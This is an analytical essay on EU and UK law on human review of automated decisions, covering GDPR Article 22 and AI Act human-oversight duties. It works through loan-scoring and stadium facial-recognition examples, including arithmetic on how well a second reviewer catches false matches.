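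The answer would be less certain if she had glanced at a one-page summary of all 200 applications and reopened those where something looked wrong, such as a rent higher than the stated income. For a small loan with few relevant facts, a brief look by someone who can act on what they find might be enough. The guidance doesn't settle this, so a bank that relied on such a brief review would be taking a risk.

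In the most expensive version, officers read every file, including the applicant's comments, and record a reason for each outcome. This probably takes all 200 decisions outside Article 22. The officers' review could still fail to count as meaningful if a daily quota left them two minutes per file, or if managers reprimanded officers whose approval of a low-scoring applicant turned out to be wrong.

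It is hard to judge the role of an officer who reads everything carefully but has agreed with the model every time for a year. The model may be right about people with very low scores, but WP251 refers to actual influence on the result, and the officer's record shows none. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the frequency of overrides as a starting point for investigation, which seems right. If a bank aimed for a fixed number of overrides, its officers would only learn to overturn a few refusals at random.

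### Before the refusal or after the complaint

The bank could also leave the refusals to software and have a person review only the files of applicants who complain. That review comes after the decision, so the refusals remain solely automated and still need an exception. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explicitly warned the Dutch tax administration about this in the August 2025 letter, rejecting the idea that human intervention after a decision makes automated profiling permissible.

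Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the applicant a right to have a person review the decision afterwards. The reviewer needs the same authority and competence as someone who acts before the decision, but must consider more information. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that, under the draft guidelines, the review should cover all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. For example, an applicant can send proof that she repaid a loan that the credit agency still lists. An officer who reads her file before the decision may never learn of the repayment.

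The drawback is delay, since the GDPR generally gives a company a month to respond to such a request, and the flat may be gone by then. Later review can't help much when a decision takes effect too quickly for anyone to step in. AEPD gives boarding a flight and attending an event as examples. If a stadium wrongly throws out a visitor, it can apologise and refund the ticket, but the visitor will still have missed the match.

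### The value of a minimal reviewer

If the bank relies on consent to automate its refusals, Article 22's safeguards apply. The bank must also give applicants information about the logic behind the decision, though Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars have long disagreed about whether the right to this information is limited to Article 22 decisions. If an officer reads every file before a refusal is issued, Article 22 requires none of this.

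Hogan Lovells, a law firm, advises companies to use the Spanish criteria to determine whether their human involvement is substantial enough to exempt them from the Article 22 regime. The advice is proper, but it gives a company a reason to pay for only enough review to qualify, because anything more costs money and brings no further exemption. This can leave the applicant worse off. A genuine three-minute review by an officer might take the refusal outside Article 22, and the applicant would then lose her right under that article to put her case to someone who would have spent half an hour on it.

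SCHUFA has arguably made it harder for a bank to show that a human's part in a decision is meaningful. An officer who nearly always follows the score may not be enough, according to a government letter on the judgment published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The score in SCHUFA came from a separate agency, but the same reasoning should probably apply to a bank that builds its own model.

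Another reply is that most of the GDPR applies whether or not a human takes part. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) makes this point about the parallel rules for EU institutions. The bank's data must still be accurate and its processing fair. The bank must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned, when it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The GDPR applies this duty to decisions "based on" such evaluation, without the word "solely", so adding an officer doesn't remove it. In consumer lending, the right to human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive also still applies when an officer is involved.

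Requiring human intervention to be meaningful is sound in law, but its effect can depend heavily on enforcement, as the Dutch tax administration shows. In 2025 it told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it used more than 100 tools to select cases such as tax returns for extra attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools, and the authority asked it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. It had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested only a very small number for bias. For more than half, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented basis.

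These figures come from the administration's own answers, and selection for an ordinary check doesn't usually affect a taxpayer significantly. But years after the GDPR took effect, this large public body had still largely failed to perform the duties that should protect people when Article 22 doesn't apply. Loan applicants have little reason to assume that a private bank does better. Organisations therefore have an incentive to appoint a reviewer who does the minimum, and the SCHUFA ruling probably limits that incentive more than the general duties do.

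### The UK's separate rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU regulators had to infer the "meaningful" requirement from the word "solely", because the EU's Article 22 does not state it.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, lists much the same criteria as WP251 and its Spanish and Dutch successors. It is more explicit that a reviewer must meet them for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. The companion page, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), uses "involvement" for a person's part before a decision and "intervention" for a review afterwards,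 while the Dutch authority uses one term for both.

On other points the British draft looks more lenient. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, without mentioning whether the manager asked about reasons for the lateness, such as a dentist's appointment. It also suggests that software isn't making a decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A British bank that refused everyone earning less than a fixed amount might try that argument, although income reveals more about a person than a type of card does.

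The reform also changes why a company might add a nominal reviewer. UK law now allows companies to make most significant decisions by machine alone if they offer safeguards, and keeps its main restriction for sensitive data. A British lender that adds a token reviewer would usually be trying to avoid the safeguards, since the general prohibition is gone. The ICO published the revised draft on 31 March 2026 and still labelled it a draft in June. The final text will interpret British law and won't bind any court that applies Article 22 in the EU.

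## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

If a capable officer considers each refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to the bank, but the AI Act still does. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI* reports the European Commission's view that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

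### How a system becomes high-risk

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the two conditions for classing an AI system as high-risk under the product route. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that calculates doses inside an insulin pump would probably meet both conditions. The 2026 amendments exclude software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

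Article 14, the provision on human oversight, doesn't apply directly to all of these products. Sector-specific laws govern cars and aircraft and will include corresponding requirements "in due course", according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For most other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's duties for those products, including human oversight.

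The other way a system can be high-risk is if its use is listed in Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which covers eight areas from biometrics to the courts. The list includes credit scoring but not software for detecting financial fraud, so the credit-scoring entry doesn't cover the bank's tool for spotting forged payslips. Under the Act, a provider defines its system's purpose through its advertising as well as its manual. If a vendor's manual describes a model as "customer insight" but its brochure promises instant loan decisions, the model has a credit-scoring purpose.

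Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Four kinds of task qualify. In a bank's loan department, they might cover software that:

- turns scanned payslips into a table, as a narrow procedural task;
- improves the wording of a letter that an officer has already written;
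- looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the officer's assessment unless a person properly reviews the finding;
- translates documents before an officer assesses the application.

Profiling always rules out the exemption, so a lending tool can be exempt if it only handles an applicant's paperwork, but not if it assesses the applicant. Even software that looks for unusual patterns could lose the exemption if it tracks individual loan officers, because evaluating someone's performance at work is also profiling.

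A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale or into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified the registration but kept both duties.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out for comment in May. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

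### What the provider has to design

The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its user interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A vendor whose model sends only a "yes" or "no" to the bank's software, with nothing for an officer to look at, would probably not meet this requirement, however good the bank's staff are.

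The risks that human oversight is meant to reduce under Article 14 do not include a bank's losses on bad loans. A bank that trains its officers only to spot overly generous scores may manage its credit risk well, but it does little to protect applicants whom the model wrongly rejects or discriminates against.

The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, even if a vendor's manual describes the score as one factor among several, the vendor can predict that busy lenders will treat a low score as a refusal. Its oversight measures should account for this.

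A vendor may not rely on the officer to catch errors it could fix in the model. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must also control the risks it can't eliminate, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. When a model mixes up the payment histories of people who share a name, the vendor should correct the matching if it can, rather than just telling officers in the manual to watch for namesakes.

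Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, and the provider may use either or both. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the officer has entered a provisional opinion. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on the number of files per officer. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A model that refuses mortgages by itself therefore needs stronger oversight than one that suggests credit limits to an officer.

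This choice gives the vendor a reason to leave work to the bank, since writing a sentence about workloads takes almost no effort, while a better interface may take months to develop. The Act limits this incentive somewhat, because the system the vendor supplies must itself enable reviewers to do their job.

A bank that buys a system can also become its provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying one substantially, or turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a marketing model to score loan applicants. The bank then takes on the duties under Article 14. The original vendor must help by sharing known limitations and failure modes, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system.

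### Five abilities and a loan officer's screen

Article 14(4) lists five things that a system must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The bank's software could warn the officer when an applicant belongs to a group that was rare in the model's training data, such as people who became self-employed within the past two years. It could also plot the daily refusal rate, so that a jump from 20% to 35% stands out.

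They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because an officer can know that people tend to follow the machine and still do so himself. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its guide to human oversight that systems include a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust them too much. The loan software could mix test cases with wrong scores into an officer's queue and tell him afterwards which ones he missed.

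The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. An officer can learn little from a score of 540 alone, but the screen could also show that 12 in 100 past borrowers with that score fell three months behind, and which inputs lowered the score. AESIA recommends presenting general information before details, adapting the language to the reader, and showing what would have changed the result. In its example of software that awards public aid, the responsible officials can see how accurate the predictions are and whether families in similar circumstances receive similar predictions.

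Reviewers must be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The bank therefore has to let the officer assess an application without the score. Approving an applicant against the score shouldn't take more clicks than refusing her. The word "reverse" suggests that the officer should also be able to withdraw a refusal the system has already issued.

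Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. It isn't obvious what counts as safe for a loan system. If applications wait while the model is stopped, some people will lose the flat they wanted to buy. A better design would cancel refusals the bank hasn't yet sent and pass the open files to officers. With the insulin pump, switching everything off could itself be dangerous.

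Reviewers may need the five abilities to different degrees. The bank could reasonably let each officer override a single score and reserve the stop function for a duty manager, provided someone can reach the manager quickly. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) adds a check by two people.

### What the deployer owes its reviewers

Even if a vendor supplies a good screen, the bank decides who uses it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article as it stands after the Omnibus. The article's first six paragraphs have the same wording as the earlier version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

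The guidance on Article 22 already covers competence and authority, but support is less familiar, and the Act doesn't define it. For a loan officer, it should mean at least enough time for each file, someone to ask about a strange score, and managers who accept that some overrides will turn out badly. A bank that penalizes officers when their approvals go wrong, but never when they follow a wrong score, does not seem to support them.

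The bank must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. It can organise its own staff and resources as it chooses to carry out the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions require a second review of refusals of large loans, the bank can choose which department does it, but can't skip it to save money.

The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An officer reviewing a score can hardly make sense of it if the bank has entered zeros for missing rents.

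Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates. Suppose the bank finds that the model is rejecting almost everyone with a foreign qualification. If the bank has reason to think that using the model as instructed creates a risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The bank must also immediately report any serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify even without physical harm.

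If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring obligation. This provision refers only to monitoring, so the duties to suspend the system and report incidents probably still apply. It doesn't affect the requirement for competent and supported reviewers.

Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months is short for a loan, since a borrower may take longer to fall behind. The duty also covers only what the system records. A log might show that a loan officer accepted a score after 40 seconds, but the bank doesn't have to require the officer to record a reason.

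### The rules around the reviewer

The instructions for use connect the provider's duties with the deployer's. Article 13 requires them to describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the oversight measures, including those that help people interpret the output. This information can help a bank officer know when his judgement is likely to be better than the model's, which he can't learn from a vendor's general advice to "exercise human judgement".

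The Act's general duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly, became weaker in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

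Article 26(2) still requires reviewers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, so the change matters more for their colleagues. If the manager who sets the bank's thresholds isn't also assigned to oversee the model, only the weaker duty covers his training.

Article 27 requires the bank to assess its scoring model's impact on fundamental rights before first using the model. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how it could harm them. It must also explain how it will put human oversight into practice and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The bank must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the assessment if the facts change. Under the amended text, it can refer to or reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.

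Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and any company that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A privately run stadium that identifies faces in the crowd probably doesn't have to carry out the assessment, which is odd because the Act requires a stricter human check for the same technology. The bank doesn't need the authority's approval either. It may write in its assessment that a reviewer has ten minutes per file, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to check whether the reviewer actually gets that time.

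The applicant has two rights that help her question a decision. The bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about her. If the decision affects her significantly and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

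Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if an officer made the decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by software alone would mainly rely on the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Article 86 is more useful to an applicant whose file went to an officer who read the score and agreed with it. It covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

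Providers and deployers can be fined for breaching most of these duties. Under Article 99 as adopted in 2024, the maximum fine for breaching their main obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. That provision covers Articles 14 and 26 but doesn't list the impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so penalties for breaching those depend on national rules.

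### What "effective" means

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no maximum number of cases they may review per hour. If the bank's officers reject 30 of the model's 50 wrong recommendations, the vendor could call the oversight effective, but the 20 applicants who still received wrong decisions would probably dispute that.

The article can be read as requiring capability, so that a system complies if a competent person has the means to understand, override and stop it. The text supports this reading, since it requires that people "can" oversee the system and are "enabled" to do so by its design. But the word "effectively" would then add very little. The article can also be read as requiring results, which fits its stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. But results depend partly on things a provider doesn't control, such as how many files a bank gives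 each officer.

The most sensible reading probably lies in between. A provider should have to show that trained people catch a worthwhile share of errors under the conditions it can expect, and the bank is then responsible for creating those conditions. Article 9 supports this reading because it requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable risk management measures, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Oversight is one of those measures, so a regulator could fairly ask for its test results too.

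Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose that an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to "substantially" reduce the risks from AI. They concede that setting a threshold is difficult, because there is no objective measure of "safe enough" and the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports researcher Cornelia Kutterer's suggestion that companies look to the GDPR's requirement of meaningful involvement for guidance. That requirement helps with choosing and equipping a reviewer, but the GDPR doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

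Official guidance fills little of this gap. As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, not how to comply. They also don't bind courts.

The Spanish guide is more practical. AESIA developed it with companies in a supervised trial of the Act's rules and last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus became law. It isn't binding, and the agency planned to update it once the Omnibus had passed. Besides the forced errors, it also recommends a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends with an evaluation of what people have learned. It proposes that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks should be.

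The guide is less convincing when it places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system. The Act puts its duties on providers and deployers. An officer who approves what a badly designed screen shows shouldn't bear most of the blame.

A European standard might eventually settle more of the detail. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies had not published the standard by October 2026, so following the draft may help a provider prepare but creates no legal presumption that its system complies.

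### Articles 14 and 22 side by side

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects | A high-risk AI system, even if a person makes every decision |
| Duty-holder | The controller | The provider for the design; the deployer for staffing and use, under Article 26 |
| Timing of review | Before the decision, to avoid the restriction; afterwards on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | While the system is in use, with no fixed point for each decision |
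| Standard | Meaningful human involvement | Effective oversight that suits the risks, autonomy and context |
| Remedy for the person | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the decision; complaint or lawsuit | None in Article 14 itself; an explanation under Article 86 and a complaint to the market surveillance authority |

The last row shows the largest difference for the applicant. Article 14 protects her only indirectly, through the quality of the system and of the people who oversee it, and she can't use the article to demand that anyone reopen her file.

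### Monitoring compared with approving each case

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may nevertheless protect people better than a rule requiring a human in each decision. They compare a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, to a gate, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, to a switch. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate, which a company can staff with someone who approves everything. Effective oversight requires a person whom the company has prepared to intervene and who has the power to do so.

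Suppose 200 loan applicants a day score below the bank's lower threshold. With a gate, one officer must approve each refusal, which gives him 2.4 minutes per file in an eight-hour day. With a switch, the software sends each refusal after an hour unless the officer intervenes. He spends half his day looking for patterns and the other half reading 20 files, at 12 minutes each.

Suppose a credit agency changes its data format, and the model starts counting repaid loans as open debts for 30 of the day's applicants. To the officer at the gate, each of them looks like an ordinary person with too much debt. The officer at the switch can see that refusals based on this agency's data have doubled, open a few files and halt the model. That would protect the applicants whose refusals are still pending and everyone who applies the next day.

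But suppose the only error concerns one woman, whose file contains the missed payments of somebody with the same name. No chart will show this error, and a monitoring officer who picks 20 files at random has a one in ten chance of opening hers. The officer approving her decision has the file in front of him and might notice that the addresses don't match. Monitoring is therefore better for finding errors that share a cause, while approval is better for finding isolated ones. Approval also ensures that somebody has looked at her case, which matters if you think she is owed a hearing.

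Baum and Laux also compare the best form of monitoring with the worst form of human approval. They claim only that good monitoring "may" offer stronger protection than the wording of Article 22 seems to demand. But regulators and courts have gone beyond that wording, and a person who approves everything without real influence doesn't satisfy Article 22. Monitoring also leaves the 180 refusals that nobody opens within Article 22.

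Their claim that oversight is by definition external to the decision does not fully fit the AI Act. Article 14 mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, and its rule for biometric identification requires human confirmation before anyone acts on the result. Baum and Laux reply that one person can both make decisions and oversee them, but they warn of a conflict between the two roles. For example, an officer who has to clear 200 files is part of the process he is supposed to question. They suggest spreading oversight over several levels, so that someone independent reviews overall patterns while the officer handles individual cases.

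For the bank, this would mean having officers decide the refusals and a separate team watch the model, with the power to stop it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that Baum and Laux cite, describes how automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. A team member who only watches charts will slowly get worse at recognizing a sound loan application, so the bank should probably have the team's members decide some applications themselves every week.

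## The two-person check for biometric identification

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider and deployer decide whether a person approves each case or monitors the system as a whole, but Article 14(5) removes that choice for remote biometric identification. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a photograph on its watchlist, at least two people must confirm the match before the stadium acts on it. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, explains that the extra check is needed because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person.

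### Which systems need two people

The rule covers remote biometric identification, which is listed in point 1(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count identification by voice, gait or typing rhythm as well as by face. Software that follows a man from camera to camera by his red scarf is outside the rule, because a scarf isn't biometric data.

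A stadium can't avoid the two-person check by putting up signs, because in the Commission's view people who merely know about the cameras are not actively involved in the identification.

A short watchlist doesn't remove the need for the two-person check either, because the Commission's draft accepts a reference database that contains only one person's data. The guide to human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, distinguishes "identification", a search through a whole population, from "recognition", a search within a limited group, and notes that the Act refers to identification. A stadium with 500 banned visitors on its list might conclude from this, contrary to the Commission's draft, that it only does recognition.

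The category also includes some uses that do not threaten anyone's liberty. One of the Commission's examples is software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Unless an exemption applies, two people would apparently have to confirm that a clip shows a particular minister before the archive labels it with his name. The second person's check seems unlikely to prevent any significant consequences.

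The rule does not cover identity verification. When a traveller uses an automatic border gate, the software checks only whether her face matches the one photograph stored in her passport's chip. Recital 17 of the Act justifies the exclusion on the grounds that such checks have a minor impact compared with systems that may process the faces of many people without their involvement.

There is also a statistical reason for the exclusion. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 200,000 comparisons, someone who tries to travel on a stranger's passport has a one in 200,000 chance of fooling the gate. A stadium that uses the same software to compare 40,000 visitors with 500 watchlist photographs makes 20 million comparisons, so it should expect about 100 false alerts in an evening. The exclusion does not cover a border gate that simultaneously compares the traveller's face with a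 criminal database, because the Commission treats that as remote biometric identification.

### What the two people have to do

Under Article 14(5), the deployer may take "no action or decision" on the basis of the system's identification until two people have confirmed it. Throwing a visitor out is an action, and sending a guard to question him probably is too. Keeping him in view on another camera while staff compare the photographs is harder to classify, but allowing it seems reasonable, since it affects him very little and he could otherwise disappear into the crowd. The rule applies only to identifications that come from the system, so a steward who recognises a banned man without the system's help can act alone.

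The two-person check applies to the stadium through its vendor, the system's provider. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider's oversight measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on a match before two people have confirmed it. The vendor can program the software to withhold the guard's instructions until then. It can also describe a procedure in the manual, which the stadium must follow. The software lock comes much closer to ensuring the check than the written procedure does, particularly on a busy evening.

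The two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification. The Act doesn't define "separately". At a minimum, each person must make their own comparison, so two colleagues who look at one screen and press one button would not comply. On a stricter reading, neither should know the other's answer before giving their own. The wording doesn't clearly require this, but without it the second person may simply endorse the first person's answer. "Confirmed" is clearer, since a reviewer who thinks a match is only possible has not confirmed it.

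Article 14(5) doesn't specify what happens when the two people disagree. Since it requires "at least two" confirmations, a stadium could respond to a rejection by asking more people until two had confirmed the match. That might comply with the wording of the rule but would defeat its purpose. A sensible procedure would treat the first rejection as final, or at least require a new image before anyone checks again.

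Both reviewers must be people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Recital 73 allows them to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. A small venue with a single operator on duty could therefore pay a security company to provide the second reviewer remotely. Under the same recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delays.

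### One alert, from score to action

At 20:14 a camera above the north stand films a man returning from the bar. His face has a similarity of 0.83 to one of the 500 watchlist photographs. The stadium has set the threshold at 0.80, so an alert with both images appears in the control room.

The operator compares features that change slowly, such as the shape of the ears and any scars, and pays less attention to the beard. She confirms the match. The software then sends the two images to a colleague in another room without showing him her answer or the score. He confirms it too, and a guard then receives the photographs and the seat number. If either reviewer had rejected the match, the software would have closed the alert.

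The guard asks the man for his name and a document, which may still show that both reviewers were wrong. If they were right, they have established only who he is, and his ban might have expired in June. Article 14(5) doesn't require two people to check whether the ban is still in force, but the stadium has to check this before it throws him out.

The guard could perhaps serve as the second reviewer, since he can see the man's actual face instead of a grainy image. But if he walks up to the man and questions him, he may already be acting on a match that only one person has confirmed, so he would have to compare the man with the photograph from a few metres away before speaking to him. He would also know what his colleague thought, because the control room had sent him.

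The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum that a remote biometric identification system must be able to record: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. Recital 73 suggests that an automatic record of the separate verifications can be enough, without a signed form.

These minimum contents are weak evidence that a real check took place. They include the reviewers' identities but not their answers, how long they took, or whether the second reviewer could see the first one's decision. A log could therefore list two names for every alert even if one reviewer approved each match within a second. AESIA (2025) adds useful details in its record-keeping guide, such as the confidence level, the camera and the location. Its example, a face-recognition system for clocking in at work,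 is a strange choice because employees who step up to a sensor are arguably taking an active part, so the two-person rule may not cover them.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a single reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the 100 false alerts in the earlier example, guards approach 20 innocent visitors. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first would wrongly confirm 20% of those 20, so guards would approach only four.

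Independence is a strong assumption. Two people who look at the same blurred image of a banned man's brother will tend to make the same mistake. The correlation between their errors, *r*, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always err on the same alerts. If each reviewer has an error rate of *p*, the probability that both are wrong is

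p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both err. The second follows from the definition of correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, which is the probability of a joint error minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, the probability of a joint error is 4% plus 8%, or 12%. The second reviewer then stops eight of the 20 mistakes that got past the first, instead of the 16 an independent reviewer would stop.

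The second check also increases the number of genuine matches that are missed, because each one now needs two confirmations. If each reviewer confirms 90% of genuine matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 81%. If ten banned people are in the stadium and the software raises an alert for all of them, a single reviewer would confirm nine on average, while two would both confirm about eight.

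| Who checks | False alerts confirmed, of 100 | True matches confirmed, of 10 | Wrong approaches as a share of all approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4 | 8.1 | 33% |
| Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 12 | 8.55 | 58% |

Even with one reviewer who catches 80% of the false alerts, more than two thirds of the people guards approach have done nothing wrong, because very few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. British police use the same technology. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that the force covering Hampshire scanned 406,001 faces in 20 operations over a year and recorded 26 arrests.

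Together, correlated reviewers also miss fewer true matches, since they tend to miss the same ones. But this is a small benefit compared with the harm of letting through three times as many false alerts. Asking a third person after a disagreement is almost as bad. If the stadium acts whenever any two of three independent reviewers confirm a match, about ten of the 100 false alerts pass instead of four.

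Each reviewer may also look less closely because a colleague will check too. If this raises their individual error rate from 20% to 35%, about 12 in 100 false alerts pass both reviewers, even if their errors are uncorrelated. The pair would still do better than one careful reviewer, but much of the benefit of the second check would be lost.

### How well people compare faces

An error rate of 20% may be too optimistic. People recognise friends easily, even in bad photographs, but are poor at comparing images of strangers. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) studied software that Australia used to screen passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had found in a large database, and decided whether any of them showed the same person. They made mistakes on more than half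 of the lists with adult faces.

Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students, probably because officers seldom find out whether a decision was right and so learn little from experience alone. Highly trained facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher than both groups. The stadium's reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because they compare only one pair of faces at a time, but their camera images will usually be worse than passport photographs.

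*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) reports a test in which people saw 20 difficult pairs of photographs and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.93 for forensic examiners and 0.68 for students. Individuals varied widely, so a stadium could gain a lot by testing applicants before hiring them. But the examiners had months for the task and could use their usual tools, whereas a control-room operator may have 30 seconds.

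The experiment also supports combining judgments. Averaging several examiners' ratings raised accuracy and made it less dependent on who was on duty. An average, though, lets one examiner's confident yes outweigh another's hesitant no, while Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires both to say yes. That requirement will reduce false confirmations, but it can't also increase the number of true matches confirmed, as a good average might.

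One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners together. This does not mean a stadium should replace its second reviewer with software, because its software has already selected the pair for the similarity of the faces, and counting the same score again adds nothing. This selection also makes the reviewers' work harder, because the strangers who trigger alerts are the ones who look most like somebody on the watchlist.

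Seeing the software's answer can also influence people. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some pairs came with a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the same or different. The ratings shifted toward the judgment on the label, and it made no difference whether the supposed source was a computer or a human. The labels did not change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they did change how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match.

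At the stadium, every alert carries such a label, because the reviewers know that the software has found a match. A second reviewer who can see that the first has confirmed the match gets another label. The effect of labels is a good reason to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, and perhaps to mix in pairs that the software rated as different, so that an alert no longer implies a match.

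Field evidence is scarcer but consistent with this. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six live trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and decided to stop 26 people. They lost four of these in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom the system had misidentified 14. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, the officers accepted 14 of 30 known false alerts, nearly half. The numbers are small and the software has since improved, but officers are probably no better at comparing strangers' faces.

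### What hospitals have learned from double checks

There seem to be no published trials of the exact arrangement in Article 14(5), but hospitals have used a similar one for decades. Two nurses check the medicine and dose before a patient receives certain high-risk drugs. Like the stadium's reviewers, they are supposed to catch rare errors in mostly routine work.

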